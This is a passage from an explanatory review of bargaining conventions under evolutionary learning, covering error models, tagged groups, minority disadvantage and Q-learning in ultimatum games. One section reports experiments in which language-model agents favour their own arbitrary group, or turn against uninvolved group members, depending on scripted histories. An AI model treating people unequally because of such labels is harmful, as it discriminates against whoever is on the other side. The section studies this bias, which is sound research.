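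(7, 5) is now stable, so each of the three processes has selected a different convention. Ease of error alone selects equality and ease of response alone favours the second side, but together they favour the first. The first side makes all the errors that upset a convention, and it errs less readily at (7, 5), where it has 7 to lose, than at (5, 7), where it has only 5. The number of errors needed to upset each convention varies too little to offset this.

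Routes on which both sides err complicate these calculations. Hwang and Newton prove that allowing such routes lowers the resistance per agent very little in a large population, so there it is enough to compare routes on which one side repeats the same error.

Oddly, the Logit bargaining solution can also lower a side's payoff when that side's shares become more valuable to it. Suppose two sides divide something worth at most 100 to each, both value shares at face value, and they settle at 50 each. If every share then becomes 10% more valuable to side A, so that A's maximum payoff is 110, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both raise A's payoff to 55, and the egalitarian solution gives each side 52.4. The Logit solution lowers A's payoff to 47.1 and raises B's to 57.1. Hwang and colleagues explain that a higher maximum makes A-agents easier to tempt into deviating, which destabilises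 the conventions in which they were doing well.

### The demand game is more forgiving

An agent that asks for too little loses far less in the demand game than in the contract game, and Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that this makes the Nash solution much more robust in the demand game. The Nash solution is stochastically stable there under uniform errors, whether directed or not, and under undirected logit errors. Only directed logit errors select a different division, which is more equal than the Nash solution.

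The hours problem shows why. Suppose that at 50–50, some A-agents ask for 51 hours. Each of them loses 50, but only about 2% need to make this error before B-agents do better by giving way, since giving way means giving up only 2 of their 100. The resistance is therefore about 1 per member of the population. If B-agents ask for an extra hour instead, each loses 100 and about 2% of them must do so, so the resistance is 2 per member.

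But A's share can also fall through a smaller mistake. An A-agent that asks for 49 hours by mistake loses only 1. Nearly all A-agents must make this mistake before B-agents gain by asking for more, so the resistance is again about 1 per member. Moving the split is equally hard in either direction, so the population stays at 50–50, which is the Nash solution. Members of the poorer side have pushed their own share down through mistakes that each lose them very little.

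Directed errors close that route, because no agent ever asks for less than its best reply. Moving down from 50 hours now has a resistance of 2 and moving up still has a resistance of 1, so A's share rises. It stops at 58.6 hours, where both directions have a resistance of about 1.4. If *f*(*x*) is the most B can gain when A gains *x*, the Nash solution satisfies

*f*(*x*)/*x* = −*f*′(*x*),

and the new solution satisfies

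(*f*(*x*)/*x*)² = −*f*′(*x*).

Squaring the ratio of the two payoffs makes inequality count for more. The result lies between the Nash solution, which would give A 50 hours, and the egalitarian solution, which would give A 66.7 hours.

In designing a population of bargaining agents, the penalty for asking too little may therefore matter as much as how the agents explore. The four kinds of error lead to four different predictions if the protocol cancels the deal whenever two proposals fail to match, but three of them lead to the same prediction if it accepts any two compatible demands.

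### Agents that dislike uncertainty

Errors can stay the same while the best reply changes. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, replace an agent's expected payoff with

(1/ρ) ln E[e^(ρ*R*)],

where *R* is the uncertain payoff and E is the average over possible opponents. A positive ρ gives extra weight to good outcomes and describes a risk-seeking agent. A negative ρ gives extra weight to bad ones, and ρ = 0 brings back the ordinary average. With ρ = −0.5, an even chance of 7 or 1 is worth about 2.3 to the agent instead of 4.

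In one of their games, two members of a single population each get 4 if both choose the first action and 3 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, whoever chose the first gets 0 and the other gets 2. In the long run, risk-neutral agents who make uniform errors mostly choose the second action, although everyone would get more if they all chose the first. Risk-seeking agents choose the first. The change comes at ρ ≈ 0.28, where leaving either convention takes the same number of errors, so a moderate taste for risk is enough to change which convention agents follow.

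Another of their games has two populations with conflicting interests. Population 1 gets 7 in the first convention and 4 in the second, while population 2 gets 5 and 6. Population 1 can also guarantee itself 4 by choosing the second action. With 100 risk-neutral agents on each side, leaving the first convention takes 50 errors and leaving the second takes 34, so the first is stochastically stable. If population 1's ρ falls to −0.5, leaving the first convention takes only 19 errors, and the second becomes stable instead. Mohammadi and colleagues also ran 250 simulations of 1,500 choices for each setting. Consistent with the direction of these changes, more runs ended in the first convention as population 1 became more risk-seeking.

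These games have two actions and don't model the division of a fixed total, but the result agrees with Young's model, in which cautious sellers also ended up with less. But if one convention pays everyone at least as much as the other and its action also protects better against a mismatch, it is stable under both uniform and logit errors, whatever the agents' attitude to risk.

### Can the theory select anything?

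If the prediction changes whenever the errors change, stochastic stability may not predict anything. Bergin and Lipman raised this objection in 1996. An equilibrium is strict if each agent would do worse by changing only its own action. They proved that suitable error rates can make any strict equilibrium stochastically stable, as long as the rates can differ between states of the population.

In the earlier example with two conventions, leaving A took three errors and leaving B took two, so A was stable. Now suppose agents err with probability ε at A but only ε² at B, perhaps because they are more careful when B is in force. The chance of leaving A is still about ε³, but the chance of leaving B is (ε²)² = ε⁴, so B is now the stable convention. With ε = 0.01, the population leaves A about once in a million periods and B about once in a hundred million.

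Hwang and Newton reply that the choice of error model is less arbitrary than this suggests. The Logit bargaining solution follows from a family of rules, not only the exact logit formula. Under these rules, errors become exponentially rarer as the payoff an agent loses by making them rises. The family includes rules for agents that compare their current action with one alternative at a time. So a researcher needs to know how error rates vary with the lost payoff and the direction of the error, but not every detail of how agents choose.

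Bergin and Lipman asked for justifiable restrictions on errors. Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, address this in the laboratory. A stochastically stable state may take far too long to observe, but errors happen constantly and can be counted.

### How people err

Lim and Neary had groups of 20 people play a game for 200 rounds. Each person chose between two actions and earned more when more of the others chose the same action. In the first version of the game, 11 people preferred to coordinate on one action and 9 preferred the other. Before each choice, participants saw a summary of the previous round only, so their information was close to what the theory assumes.

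More than 92% of choices were best replies to the previous round. Errors depended on the payoff of the best reply but not on the payoff of the erroneous action, so they were neither uniform nor quite logit. They were also strongly directed toward the action people preferred. Hwang and Rey-Bellet report that people in this experiment erred 2.25% of the time when the best reply was their preferred action, and 20.85% of the time when it was the other one. Some participants explained afterwards that they had deviated on purpose to signal unhappiness with the current state.

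In the contract game, this pattern differs little from logit errors, because an error at a settled convention earns nothing and so loses exactly the best reply's payoff. The difference would matter in the demand game. Under the logit rule, asking for slightly too little is a common mistake because it lowers the payoff only a little, but it would be no more common than other mistakes if only the best reply's payoff counted. Such mistakes would then no longer keep the hours problem at the Nash solution, and the division would be the more equal one even without directed errors.

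In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (2016), Mäs and Nax studied people who interacted only with their neighbours on a network. They didn't know the shape of the network or what others earned. Participants chose the best reply in 96% of decisions. Errors were rarer when they meant a larger loss of payoff, and when the best reply was the participant's preferred option. Lim and Neary point out that half of these treatments had only six possible payoffs, compared with 80 in each of their own, so the effect of payoff loss is harder to measure there. Mäs and Nax also found that errors did not cluster much in time or among neighbours, although some individuals erred more than others. This supports, at least for people, the theory's assumption that errors are independent.

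When there are only two actions, an agent that errs can only choose the other one, so it is hard to tell whether it did so on purpose. Hwang and colleagues therefore used a contract game with five contracts. They ran five sessions of 200 rounds, with ten people on each side. Participants knew their own payoffs and what the other side had chosen in the last round. They were not told what the other side earned, so that they wouldn't simply apply an idea of fairness they already held.

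Over 90% of choices were best replies. Of the 1,012 errors, 844 (83%) were directed. Some errors would be directed even if they were random. When three of the four other contracts would have paid a participant more, 75% of random errors would be directed, and between 94% and 97% of actual errors were. When only one would have paid more, 25% of random errors would be directed, compared with 30% and 55% of actual errors in the two such cases. Participants who were doing badly also erred more often. When the fourth contract was the best reply, participants on the side it favoured erred about 2% of the time, and those on the other side 11%.

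Hwang and colleagues conclude that the egalitarian solution is the most likely of the four to prevail in the long run, because errors were directed and sensitive to cost. But only one session reached the egalitarian contract. Three reached the Nash contract, and one reached the contract closest to both the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Logit solutions. This doesn't refute the prediction, because 200 rounds are enough to observe the first convention but not the long-run one. In three pilot sessions where people could see the other side's payoffs, all three groups reached the egalitarian contract within a few rounds, probably because participants already had ideas about fairness.

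Two details of the data make the long-run prediction less secure. The first is that 17% of errors were not directed. As the error rate goes to zero, the prediction is the same whether undirected errors are as common as directed ones or five times rarer. As long as people sometimes offer the other side everything, the extreme routes remain possible and the left-hand column of the classification applies. At ordinary error rates a factor of five matters, so the directed results can still be the better guide.

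The other is that the cost of an error had only a weak effect on how likely it was. Hwang and colleagues estimate that an error was between 27% and 45% less likely if it lost 100 tokens more, about what an average round paid. Logit theory describes the limit in which the same difference makes an error almost infinitely rarer. Still, even a small difference in cost could outweigh the tiny differences in how many errors it takes to upset each convention, because directed errors upset every convention when about half of one side errs.

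Errors also became less frequent over time in both five-contract and two-action experiments. The theory assumes that the error rate stays fixed while a population moves between conventions. If errors become rare quickly enough, the population may stay in the first convention it reaches. The same could happen with reinforcement learners programmed to explore less as they gain experience.

For artificial agents, the kind of error can be a design choice. A reinforcement learner that explores by picking an action at random makes uniform errors, and one whose probability of picking an action rises exponentially with that action's stored value makes logit errors. Neither kind is directed unless the designer makes it so. Researchers have to measure a language model's errors as they measure people's, by fitting a choice rule to its behaviour.

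The developer's choice of reward scale can also affect which convention emerges. Doubling all of one side's payoffs doesn't change the probability of uniform errors, but it does change the probability of logit errors, which depends on the absolute size of the loss. If a developer rescales each agent's rewards so that its best possible outcome is worth 1, agents that make directed logit errors in the contract game equalise the rescaled payoffs, so each side gets the same fraction of its maximum. In the original units, this is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead of the egalitarian one.

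### Why an equal split proves little

The Logit solution, like the three standard solutions, gives 50–50 when two sides divide money they value alike. Hwang and Newton list symmetry among the properties that all four solutions share. If the sides also have equal numbers and learn in the same way, swapping their labels changes nothing. In the demand game, both the Nash condition and the condition with the squared ratio hold at 50–50.

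The table gives A's share in three problems. In the first, tokens are worth the same to both sides. In the second, each token is worth twice as much to B. The third adds the limit from the hours problem, so B can use only 60 of the 100 tokens.

| Game and errors | Equal value | Worth double to B | Double, and B can use only 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, undirected uniform | 50 | 50 | 62.5 |
| Contract, directed uniform | 50 | 50 | 50 |
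| Contract, undirected logit | 50 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Contract, directed logit | 50 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Demand, uniform (either kind) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Demand, undirected logit | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Demand, directed logit | 50 | 58.6 | 58.6 |

So if a population of AI agents settles on equal shares of a plain sum of money, that result fits every row. It also fits explanations that don't involve errors, such as a language model having been trained on many texts that call a 50–50 split fair. An unequal result would be more informative, because it would suggest that the sides differed in some way or that the population had not yet reached its long-run convention.

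Making tokens worth more to one side separates logit from uniform errors in the contract game. Separating the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from the Nash solution also requires a limit like B's 60 hours, or some other bend in the set of feasible payoffs. Even then, the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Logit solutions differ by only half a token in the third problem, so an experiment would need both asymmetric versions to tell all four solutions apart. It would also need to measure the agents' errors directly, because a population may stay in its first convention throughout.

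## Agents that can see which group the other belongs to

In Young's model, agents who swap roles end up at 50–50 partly because two members of one mixed population can't follow a 70–30 convention if neither knows which of them should ask for 70. Agents can use a visible mark to decide this, even one that has nothing to do with the bargain, such as eye colour or the name of the company that runs a software agent.

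### A meaningless tag

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated agents that play the demand game and can ask for only 30, 50 or 70 out of 100. They learn and err much as Young's bargainers do, except that each agent replies to the demands of its own last *m* opponents rather than to a sample from a public record. Two agents can therefore expect different demands from the same opponent. A random choice is the best reply one time in three, so agents that choose at random 20% of the time (ε = 0.2) actually err about 13% of the time.

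Without tags, 50–50 is the only convention. The population can also get stuck in a "fractious" state, in which some agents ask for 70, others ask for 30 and nobody asks for 50. An agent that has met only demands for 30 and 70 has no reason to ask for 50, because both 50 and 70 succeed only against a demand for 30. With 100 agents, a memory of 10 and ε = 0.2, one run came close to 50–50 within 80 periods (a period is one match per agent on average). Another run, from a different starting point, was fractious after 150 periods. The fractious state lasts for more than a billion periods, and agents in it get about a quarter of the total each, half of what they would get at 50–50.

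In the next experiment, 50 agents were marked as dark and 50 as light. Each agent kept a separate memory of each group and used it to choose its replies to that group. With a memory of 20 and ε = 0.2, four runs from different random starts went as follows.

| Periods | Between the groups | Within the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50–50 | 50–50 in both |
| 150 | 50–50 | 50–50 among dark agents, fractious among light agents |
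| 225 | 70–30 in favour of dark agents | 50–50 in both |
| 260 | 70–30 in favour of dark agents | 50–50 among dark agents, fractious among light agents |

Dark and light agents follow the same rules and have the same abilities. In the last two runs, light agents by chance met dark agents asking for 70 a few times too many, so they began to ask for 30. The dark agents learned to expect this, and from then on each group's demand was the best reply to the other's.

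### What it takes to break each convention

Under a 50–50 convention, an agent lowers its demand to 30 once more than 40% of the demands it remembers from the other group are for 70, as the buyer in the earlier example did after seeing five in ten. Low demands are much less disruptive, because an agent starts asking for 70 only when more than 5/7 (about 71%) of the demands it remembers are for 30.

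At 70–30, the stronger group changes its demand after a smaller share of mistakes by the other side than the weaker group does. Members of the stronger group remember the weaker group asking for 30. If a fraction *p* of those remembered demands are for 50 instead, asking for 70 earns 70(1 − *p*) and asking for 50 earns 50, so the stronger agent switches to 50 once *p* passes 2/7, or about 29%. Members of the weaker group start asking for 70 only when more than 43% of the demands they remember are for 30, and for 50 only when more than 60% are for 50.

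Equality is therefore harder to leave. The two groups can settle on three conventions with each other (50–50, 70–30 and 30–70). The easiest moves into 50–50 from the other two total 2/7 + 2/7, or 0.57. The easiest route from 30–70 to 70–30 passes through 50–50, and its moves total 2/7 + 2/5, or 0.69. The equal convention has the lowest total, so it is stochastically stable. Axtell and colleagues state that when memories are long and the population is large compared with them, equality prevails in the long run both between the groups and within them.

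### How long a convention lasts

How long is the long run? The calculation below takes ε = 0.05, so that each particular wrong demand turns up once in 60 choices. It gives the chance that, at a given moment, one agent's memory contains enough errors to change its reply. (With exactly 40% of demands for 70, the agent is indifferent and may go either way. The table counts that as enough.)

| Convention | Errors needed, memory 10 | Chance | Errors needed, memory 20 | Chance |
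|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 4 | 1 in 67,000 | 8 | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| 70–30 | 3 | 1 in 2,000 | 6 | 1 in 1.5 million |

Doubling the memory doubles the number of errors needed to disturb a convention, which roughly squares the odds against those errors occurring. The unequal convention becomes about 750 times harder to disturb and the equal one about 24,000 times harder. Longer memories thus increase the equal convention's advantage, but they also make an unequal convention last far longer once it forms.

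One agent changing its demand isn't enough to move a group. With ten agents on each side, the weaker group starts asking for 50 only when at least six of the ten stronger agents are doing so. If those six had to change independently, the chance at any moment would be about four in a billion billion with a memory of 10. This overstates the wait, because each stronger agent that gives way leaves some 50s in the weaker group's memories, which makes the next change easier. But even if the true wait were a billion times shorter, a population that played one period every second would keep its 70–30 convention for more than eight years. It would keep a 50–50 convention even longer.

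In simulations, Axtell and colleagues timed the move from the fractious state to 50–50 in a population of ten without tags. With ε = 0.1, the move took more than 100,000 periods on average at a memory of 13 and around a million at a memory of 18. The wait also grew exponentially with the number of agents. They did not time the move from 70–30 between groups to equality, because it happened too rarely to study even with ten agents of each type, a memory of 10 and ε = 0.1, which should have made it fairly easy. They left an analytical estimate of the wait as an open problem.

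Broken ergodicity, a term borrowed from physics, describes a system that can in principle reach every state but stays in one region for as long as anyone is likely to watch. At a rate of one transition per million periods, a society that lasts 1,000 periods has about a one in a thousand chance of undergoing one. For such a society, which convention forms first matters much more than which is stochastically stable.

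### When the poorer group is larger

Equality may not win even in the long run if the groups differ in size. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, study a game in which a rich and a poor group can settle on an equal or an unequal contract. Agents' errors mostly favor their own group, so poor agents sometimes insist on the equal contract and rich agents on the unequal one. One such act would be a black passenger refusing to give up a seat on a segregated bus. In the standard model, where errors are uniform, an unequal convention falls because members of the privileged group offer equality by mistake. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles consider this a poor description of how such conventions have ended.

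For example, one contract might pay 30 to the poor and 70 to the rich, while another pays 50 to each. When the unequal contract is in force, a rich agent abandons it once more than 58% (70/120) of the poor insist on equality. When the equal contract is in force, a poor agent abandons it once more than 62.5% (50/80) of the rich insist on inequality. If the two groups are the same size, the equal contract is therefore harder to displace.

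Now suppose there are 10 rich agents and 20 poor ones. Ending the unequal convention takes errors by 12 poor agents, while ending the equal one takes errors by seven rich agents. If everyone chooses at once and each agent errs 5% of the time, 12 errors among 20 agents are about 4,000 times less likely than seven among 10. The unequal convention is now stochastically stable. In large populations, the poor need to outnumber the rich by only about 7% to make the unequal convention stable in this sense.

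The result holds even when inequality is wasteful. If the unequal contract paid 20 and 60, wasting a fifth of what the two sides could share, it would still be stable once the poor outnumbered the rich by about 31%. Every agent errs at the same rate, but a large group is less likely to have most of its members err at the same time. The result therefore doesn't depend on free-riding, the usual explanation for why large groups act together less effectively.

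The ranking changes only if the groups are unequal enough and errors against one's own side are rare enough. If errors are uniform, rich agents also offer the equal contract by mistake, and 37.5% of them doing so is enough to make the poor switch to it. Equality then stays stable however many poor agents there are. The experiments with people described earlier found that errors lean strongly towards what the person prefers but aren't wholly directed, so it isn't obvious whether the ranking would change in a real population.

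Who meets whom can have the same effect as group size. In one version of the model, the poor live in villages, each village deals with two rich agents, and each rich agent deals with two villages. Suppose each village has ten people and everyone starts with the equal contract. If both rich agents who deal with one village insist on inequality, the whole village accepts the unequal contract. Each of those agents now has one compliant village out of two, which is enough to make the unequal contract their best reply. One more rich agent who insists on inequality can then get the next village to accept it. To start a shift back to equality, 12 of the 20 villagers who deal with a single rich agent must reject the unequal contract at the same time.

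Hwang, Naidu and Bowles extend this to a wide class of networks in which the poor interact locally and the elite is more "cosmopolitan". An elite also gains if it merely observes more people, just as the side with the larger sample did in Young's model. In the published version, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024) apply the argument to workers and employers, and find that a low-wage convention can withstand worker defiance that would otherwise displace it.

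### When the smaller group learns faster

The larger group loses in those examples. A different mechanism works against the smaller group while the population is still settling. Bruner, in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, called it the cultural Red King effect, after a finding in biology that the slower-evolving of two cooperating species can end up benefiting more. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, reproduced it with agents who learn from memory, as in the classes model.

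Suppose a population has 18 agents in one group and two in the other, partners meet at random, and each agent can remember ten encounters with the other group. A minority agent meets a majority agent in 18 of every 19 encounters, so it fills that memory after about 11 encounters. A majority agent needs about 95. The minority therefore adapts to the majority's opening demands before most majority agents have adapted to the minority.

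Whether that is bad for the minority depends on the demands available. If the majority's opening demands are random, split equally among high, 50 and low, the average earnings from each reply are as follows.

| Possible demands | Low earns | 50 earns | High earns | Minority tends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 50, 55 | 45 | 33.3 | 18.3 | lose |
| 30, 50, 70 | 30 | 33.3 | 23.3 | lose |
| 20, 50, 80 | 20 | 33.3 | 26.7 | gain slightly |

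The last column shows O'Connor's results, from 10,000 simulations for each setting in the main runs. When the low demand is a decent safe option, minority agents drift towards it, and the majority later learns that it can ask for more. When the low demand is very low, learning quickly becomes an advantage, because a quick learner does better by trying the high demand. The two effects aren't equally strong, since 50–50 is by far the most common result when the unequal splits are extreme.

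In the 30–50–70 game, a majority of 18 out of 20 agents took the larger share in about 20% of runs. This rose to about 85% as agents who had never met the other group were made more likely to open with a high demand. A little initial suspicion is enough to cause this, because after the first meeting agents respond to what they remember. Risk aversion also hurt the minority. It made a small but certain share more attractive, so even the 20–50–80 game favoured the majority.

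There is also some evidence from people. *On the emergence of minority disadvantage* describes 14 trials in which 112 participants, divided into groups, repeatedly played a bargaining game. Members of minority groups received less, a statistically significant difference, though the authors call the results suggestive.

These results mainly concern the first convention a population reaches. Most of O'Connor's simulations have no errors, so the population stays wherever it settles. When O'Connor added errors and measured the time spent near each convention, the results were similar, but populations move between conventions so rarely that such measurements may largely reflect where each run began. The 40% and 29% thresholds don't depend on group size, so a minority could be likely to start with the smaller share of a 70–30 convention even where 50–50 is stochastically stable.

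### The case for equality

Several results suggest that unequal conventions are less of a threat than they appear in the classes model. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues replicated the model in *New insights on the Emergence of Classes Model* and confirmed that waiting times grow with memory. But discrimination never emerged with the original 100 agents and memory of 20, and they saw it only after cutting the population to 20 agents and the memory to five.

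The starting memories may explain why. If they are filled at random, asking for 50 is the best reply on average, and with longer memories, fewer agents have a sample unusual enough to make them reply differently. Axtell and colleagues started at least one of their runs without tags near the point where all three demands earn the same, which requires memories with only about 17% of demands for 50. The decision rule also matters, since discrimination emerged much more often when Poza and colleagues had agents reply to the most common demand they remembered instead of to the average. Under that rule, a random memory is equally likely to lead to a demand for 30, 50 or 70.

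Agents' preferences may also favor equality. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* models a population of selfish agents and agents who dislike unequal results. Agents play a demand game repeatedly with the same partner and learn from that partner's past demands. Types that earn higher material payoffs then spread. The inequality-averse type takes over whenever the starting population contains both types, under a broad class of evolutionary rules.

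Their advantage comes from how pairs learn, and the payoffs show one reason why equal splits would be favoured. With demands of 25, 50 and 75, a selfish agent stops demanding 50 when half of its partner's demands are for 75. An agent that dislikes inequality as much as the one in Torsell's example keeps demanding 50 until 71% are. It also stops demanding 75 when 27% of its partner's demands are for 50, compared with 33% for a selfish agent. These agents have no tags, though, so the model doesn't show that such preferences would prevent discrimination between groups.

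The long-run argument for equality holds for groups that are alike in size and information and whose errors are not strongly directed. Many groups of software agents won't meet these conditions. A few purchasing agents run by large firms might deal with thousands of sellers' agents, each of which sees only its own transactions. If the sellers' agents also err mainly in their own favour, the model of rich and poor groups fits better. In either case, a population that has already settled at 70–30 could stay there for as long as it operates.

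### Language models in two arbitrary groups

Language-model agents also respond to a group's past behaviour. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and the agents involved received a record of what happened. Each agent then made separate decisions that differed in one respect, such as whether it could see its history or the group labels. The main experiment covered 15 OpenAI models, and Chen repeated the central tests on three Claude models.

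Favouritism here means the points given to the agent's own group minus those given to the other. When agents had to give all the points away, a group label with no history produced a median favouritism of about 6 points out of 10 among the 12 models that showed a clear effect. When they could keep points for themselves, this figure fell to about 2. History mattered more in that setting, adding roughly 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and its effect extended to strangers who carried a group label but had no record of their own. Some models reached their full level of favouritism after two rounds, while others were still changing after 10 or 20.

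Chen replaced the real histories with scripted ones to test whether the agents were following what they had seen. In one, each group favoured itself; in another, everyone split the points equally; and in a third, members of the agent's own group favoured the other group. The table shows the resulting favouritism for six models when agents could keep points and the labels were hidden.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Everyone splits equally | Own group favours the other |
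|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

The equal history brought favouritism close to zero on every model, and the contrary history reversed it on every model, which would not have happened if the agents had a fixed preference for their own side. GPT-6 Astra split the points equally in 590 of 592 replies when the societies formed their own histories, but a scripted history of favouritism changed this. Its earlier replies therefore do not show a firm commitment to equality, since Astra had opened every game with an equal split and so had only ever seen equal splits. Opus 5.5 did have a bias of its own, since it copied generosity towards the other group much more readily than favouritism towards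 its own group.

So the same model with the same meaningless labels can treat the other group well or badly, depending on ten rounds of history. This supports the assumption in the classes model that agents use a group's record to decide how to treat its members. But the simulated agents remember only groups, while Chen found that the stronger models side with a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group when they can recognise both. A group convention might be easier to disturb among agents that keep track of individuals. The size of these effects also depends on the prompt, and rewriting it in plain prose removed the effect of history on some of the small and mid-sized models.

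The experiment can't show which convention would last, because its task isn't a demand game. The recipient makes no decision, and an agent that can keep points earns most by keeping all of them, whatever the others do. Favouring one's group is therefore not a best reply that would sustain a convention, and the task has no equivalent of the 40% and 29% thresholds. The test decisions were also separate calls that were never added to the other agents' histories, so no society could move from one established pattern to another.

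The scripts also replaced the whole history, whereas waiting times depend on how an agent responds when only part of its memory is contrary. Another of Chen's tests comes closer. After ten real rounds, an agent went through five scripted ones in which two members of its own group mistreated it and the rest went along. With 12 of 15 models, the agent then gave far less even to members of its group who had taken no part. Changing a third of the record was enough to change its behaviour, but these were coordinated attacks on the agent itself, which could affect it much more than scattered errors would. To measure how many contrary demands it takes to change a language model's reply, an experiment could start models at 50–50 and at 70–30 in a demand game, add a few contrary demands to their histories at a time, and record when their replies change.

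## Reinforcement learners that divide a reward

Unlike agents in adaptive play, reinforcement learners learn from their own rewards. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, adds two things to the simple update rule given earlier. The agent keeps a separate value for each action in each situation, and it counts future rewards as well as the current one. After taking action *a* in situation *s* and receiving reward *r*, it updates

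*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *s*′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The discount factor γ sets the weight of future rewards, so only the current reward counts when γ is 0. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 0.5 in every round has a stored value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5.

With a small probability ε, the agent explores by picking an action at random, which is a uniform error. In adaptive play, an error affects only what other agents see. A Q-learner also learns from its own errors, which are often its only way to find out the current reward for an action it rarely chooses.

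Q-learners also retain old experience longer than agents in adaptive play, where anything older than *m* periods drops out of the record. An old reward loses weight only when the Q-learner repeats the same action in the same situation. With α = 0.1, ten repetitions cut that weight to 35% of what it was. An agent whose first few demands for half the pie happened to fail may therefore avoid that demand long after its opponents become willing to accept it.

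### Two learners in the ultimatum game

In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learners play the ultimatum game over a total of 1, swapping roles every round. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder picks one of the same three numbers as its threshold, the least it will accept. Each agent has a table of values for each role, with nine rows for the possible combinations of the previous round's offer and threshold, and three columns for the options it can choose now. The values start as random numbers between 0 and 1.

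The textbook prediction is an offer of 0.3, which the responder accepts. Whether pairs reach this outcome depends on how they learn. The table shows four cases with 10% exploration.

| Learning rate α | Discount factor γ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Mostly equal splits, some low offers |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Low offers, which responders accept |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | No stable pattern |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Responders accept anything, and proposers choose almost at random |

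Equal splits therefore emerge only when agents forget slowly and give future rewards a lot of weight. They also become less common as the low offer rises. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and 1% exploration, agents chose the equal split almost always when the low offer was 0.1, about 80% of the time when it was 0.25, and only about half the time when it was 0.45. The highest offer made little difference.

Refusing a low offer can benefit a responder that gives enough weight to future rewards. Suppose a responder gets *l* in every deal, and refusing once would raise all later offers to 0.5. Accepting is worth *l*/(1 − γ) and refusing is worth 0.5γ/(1 − γ), so refusing is better if the discount factor γ is greater than 2*l*. For a low offer of 0.3, this threshold is 0.6, and in the simulations the two outcomes were equally common at γ = 0.6 and α = 0.12. For a low offer of 0.45, the threshold is 0.9,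 which is again where the two outcomes were about equally common. Real proposers may need more than one refusal before they raise their offers, so this is only a rough guide.

Zheng and colleagues describe two phases. In roughly the first 60,000 rounds, agents drop the choices that lead to failed deals. Responders stop insisting on 0.8, because two of the three possible offers fall short of it, and proposers then learn that they can offer less. In the second phase, proposers discover that some responders who are getting 0.5 would accept 0.3, and they cut their offers. Some responders then hold out for 0.5 and get it, while others settle for 0.3.

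After that, pairs tend to stay where they are, partly because of their stored values. A proposer whose offers of 0.3 are always accepted keeps 0.7 a round, so it values that offer at 7 and the equal one at 5. With α = 0.1, one refusal lowers the 7 to 6.75, and it takes 16 refusals to bring it below 5. A settled responder refuses only when it explores, about once in 150 rounds at 1% exploration, so the chance of 16 refusals in a row is around one in 10³⁵. With α = 0.9, a single refusal lowers the value to 4.75 and changes the proposer's choice, which is why forgetful learners don't settle. In general, one refusal changes the choice if α exceeds 0.2/(0.7 − 0.5γ).

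Zheng and colleagues measured the results after each pair had played 100 million rounds, and they describe the outcome as a branching process in which a pair takes one path and keeps to it. They also found small movements away from equality late in the runs. A responder lowers its threshold while exploring, the proposer lowers its offer, and the pair then returns to the equal split. These look like brief departures, not changes of convention. The 80% figure therefore mostly measures how many pairs reached equality, whereas stochastic stability concerns how much time a single population spends there.

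The model also can't show that learners favour equality itself, because 0.5 was both the equal option and the middle one. Against random offers, a threshold of 0.3 earns 0.53 on average, 0.5 earns 0.43 and 0.8 earns 0.27, so the highest option starts at a disadvantage whatever its value. Offers of 0.2, 0.35 and 0.5 would make a better test.

The results were similar when roles were fixed or random, and when 50 agents in a ring each played their two neighbours. But each agent in the ring kept separate tables for each neighbour, so nothing it learned from one could affect how it treated the other. The ring therefore amounts to 50 separate pairs and doesn't show that a whole population would come to share one convention.

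### Sharing without a proposer

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which Q-learners play an ultimatum game on a grid. The agents raise, lower or keep their current offer and acceptance threshold instead of choosing from a fixed list of offers. Fairness increased when the two parameters that control the size of these adjustments were unequal. Slow forgetting and concern for the future again increased fairness, and the learners were fairer than agents that imitate successful neighbours.

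Efficient sharing can be unfair. In the minority game, an odd number of agents choose between two options, such as going to a bar or staying at home, and those in the minority win. The review by Zheng and colleagues covers a version in which Q-learners choose by a logit rule. With very little randomness, they got stuck in partly coordinated patterns, and with too much, they did worse than if they had tossed coins. At a moderate level, they used the bar as efficiently as possible. Most agents then kept to one choice while one agent kept switching, which benefited every agent except the one switching.

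The learning method can change which agents bear the burden of coordination. In another study in the review, agents adjusted their choice probabilities directly instead of storing values. They also coordinated, but each agent kept choosing almost at random, so none had to become the permanent switcher.

Populations that mix fixed-strategy agents with Q-learners can use the resource more fully than uniform ones, and one proportion of the two worked best. Some Q-learners learned to follow trends, which kept the resource from standing idle for long periods but earned those agents less in the long run. According to the review, other simple learning rules might reproduce many of these patterns, so the results don't establish reinforcement learning as the explanation.

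### Taking turns

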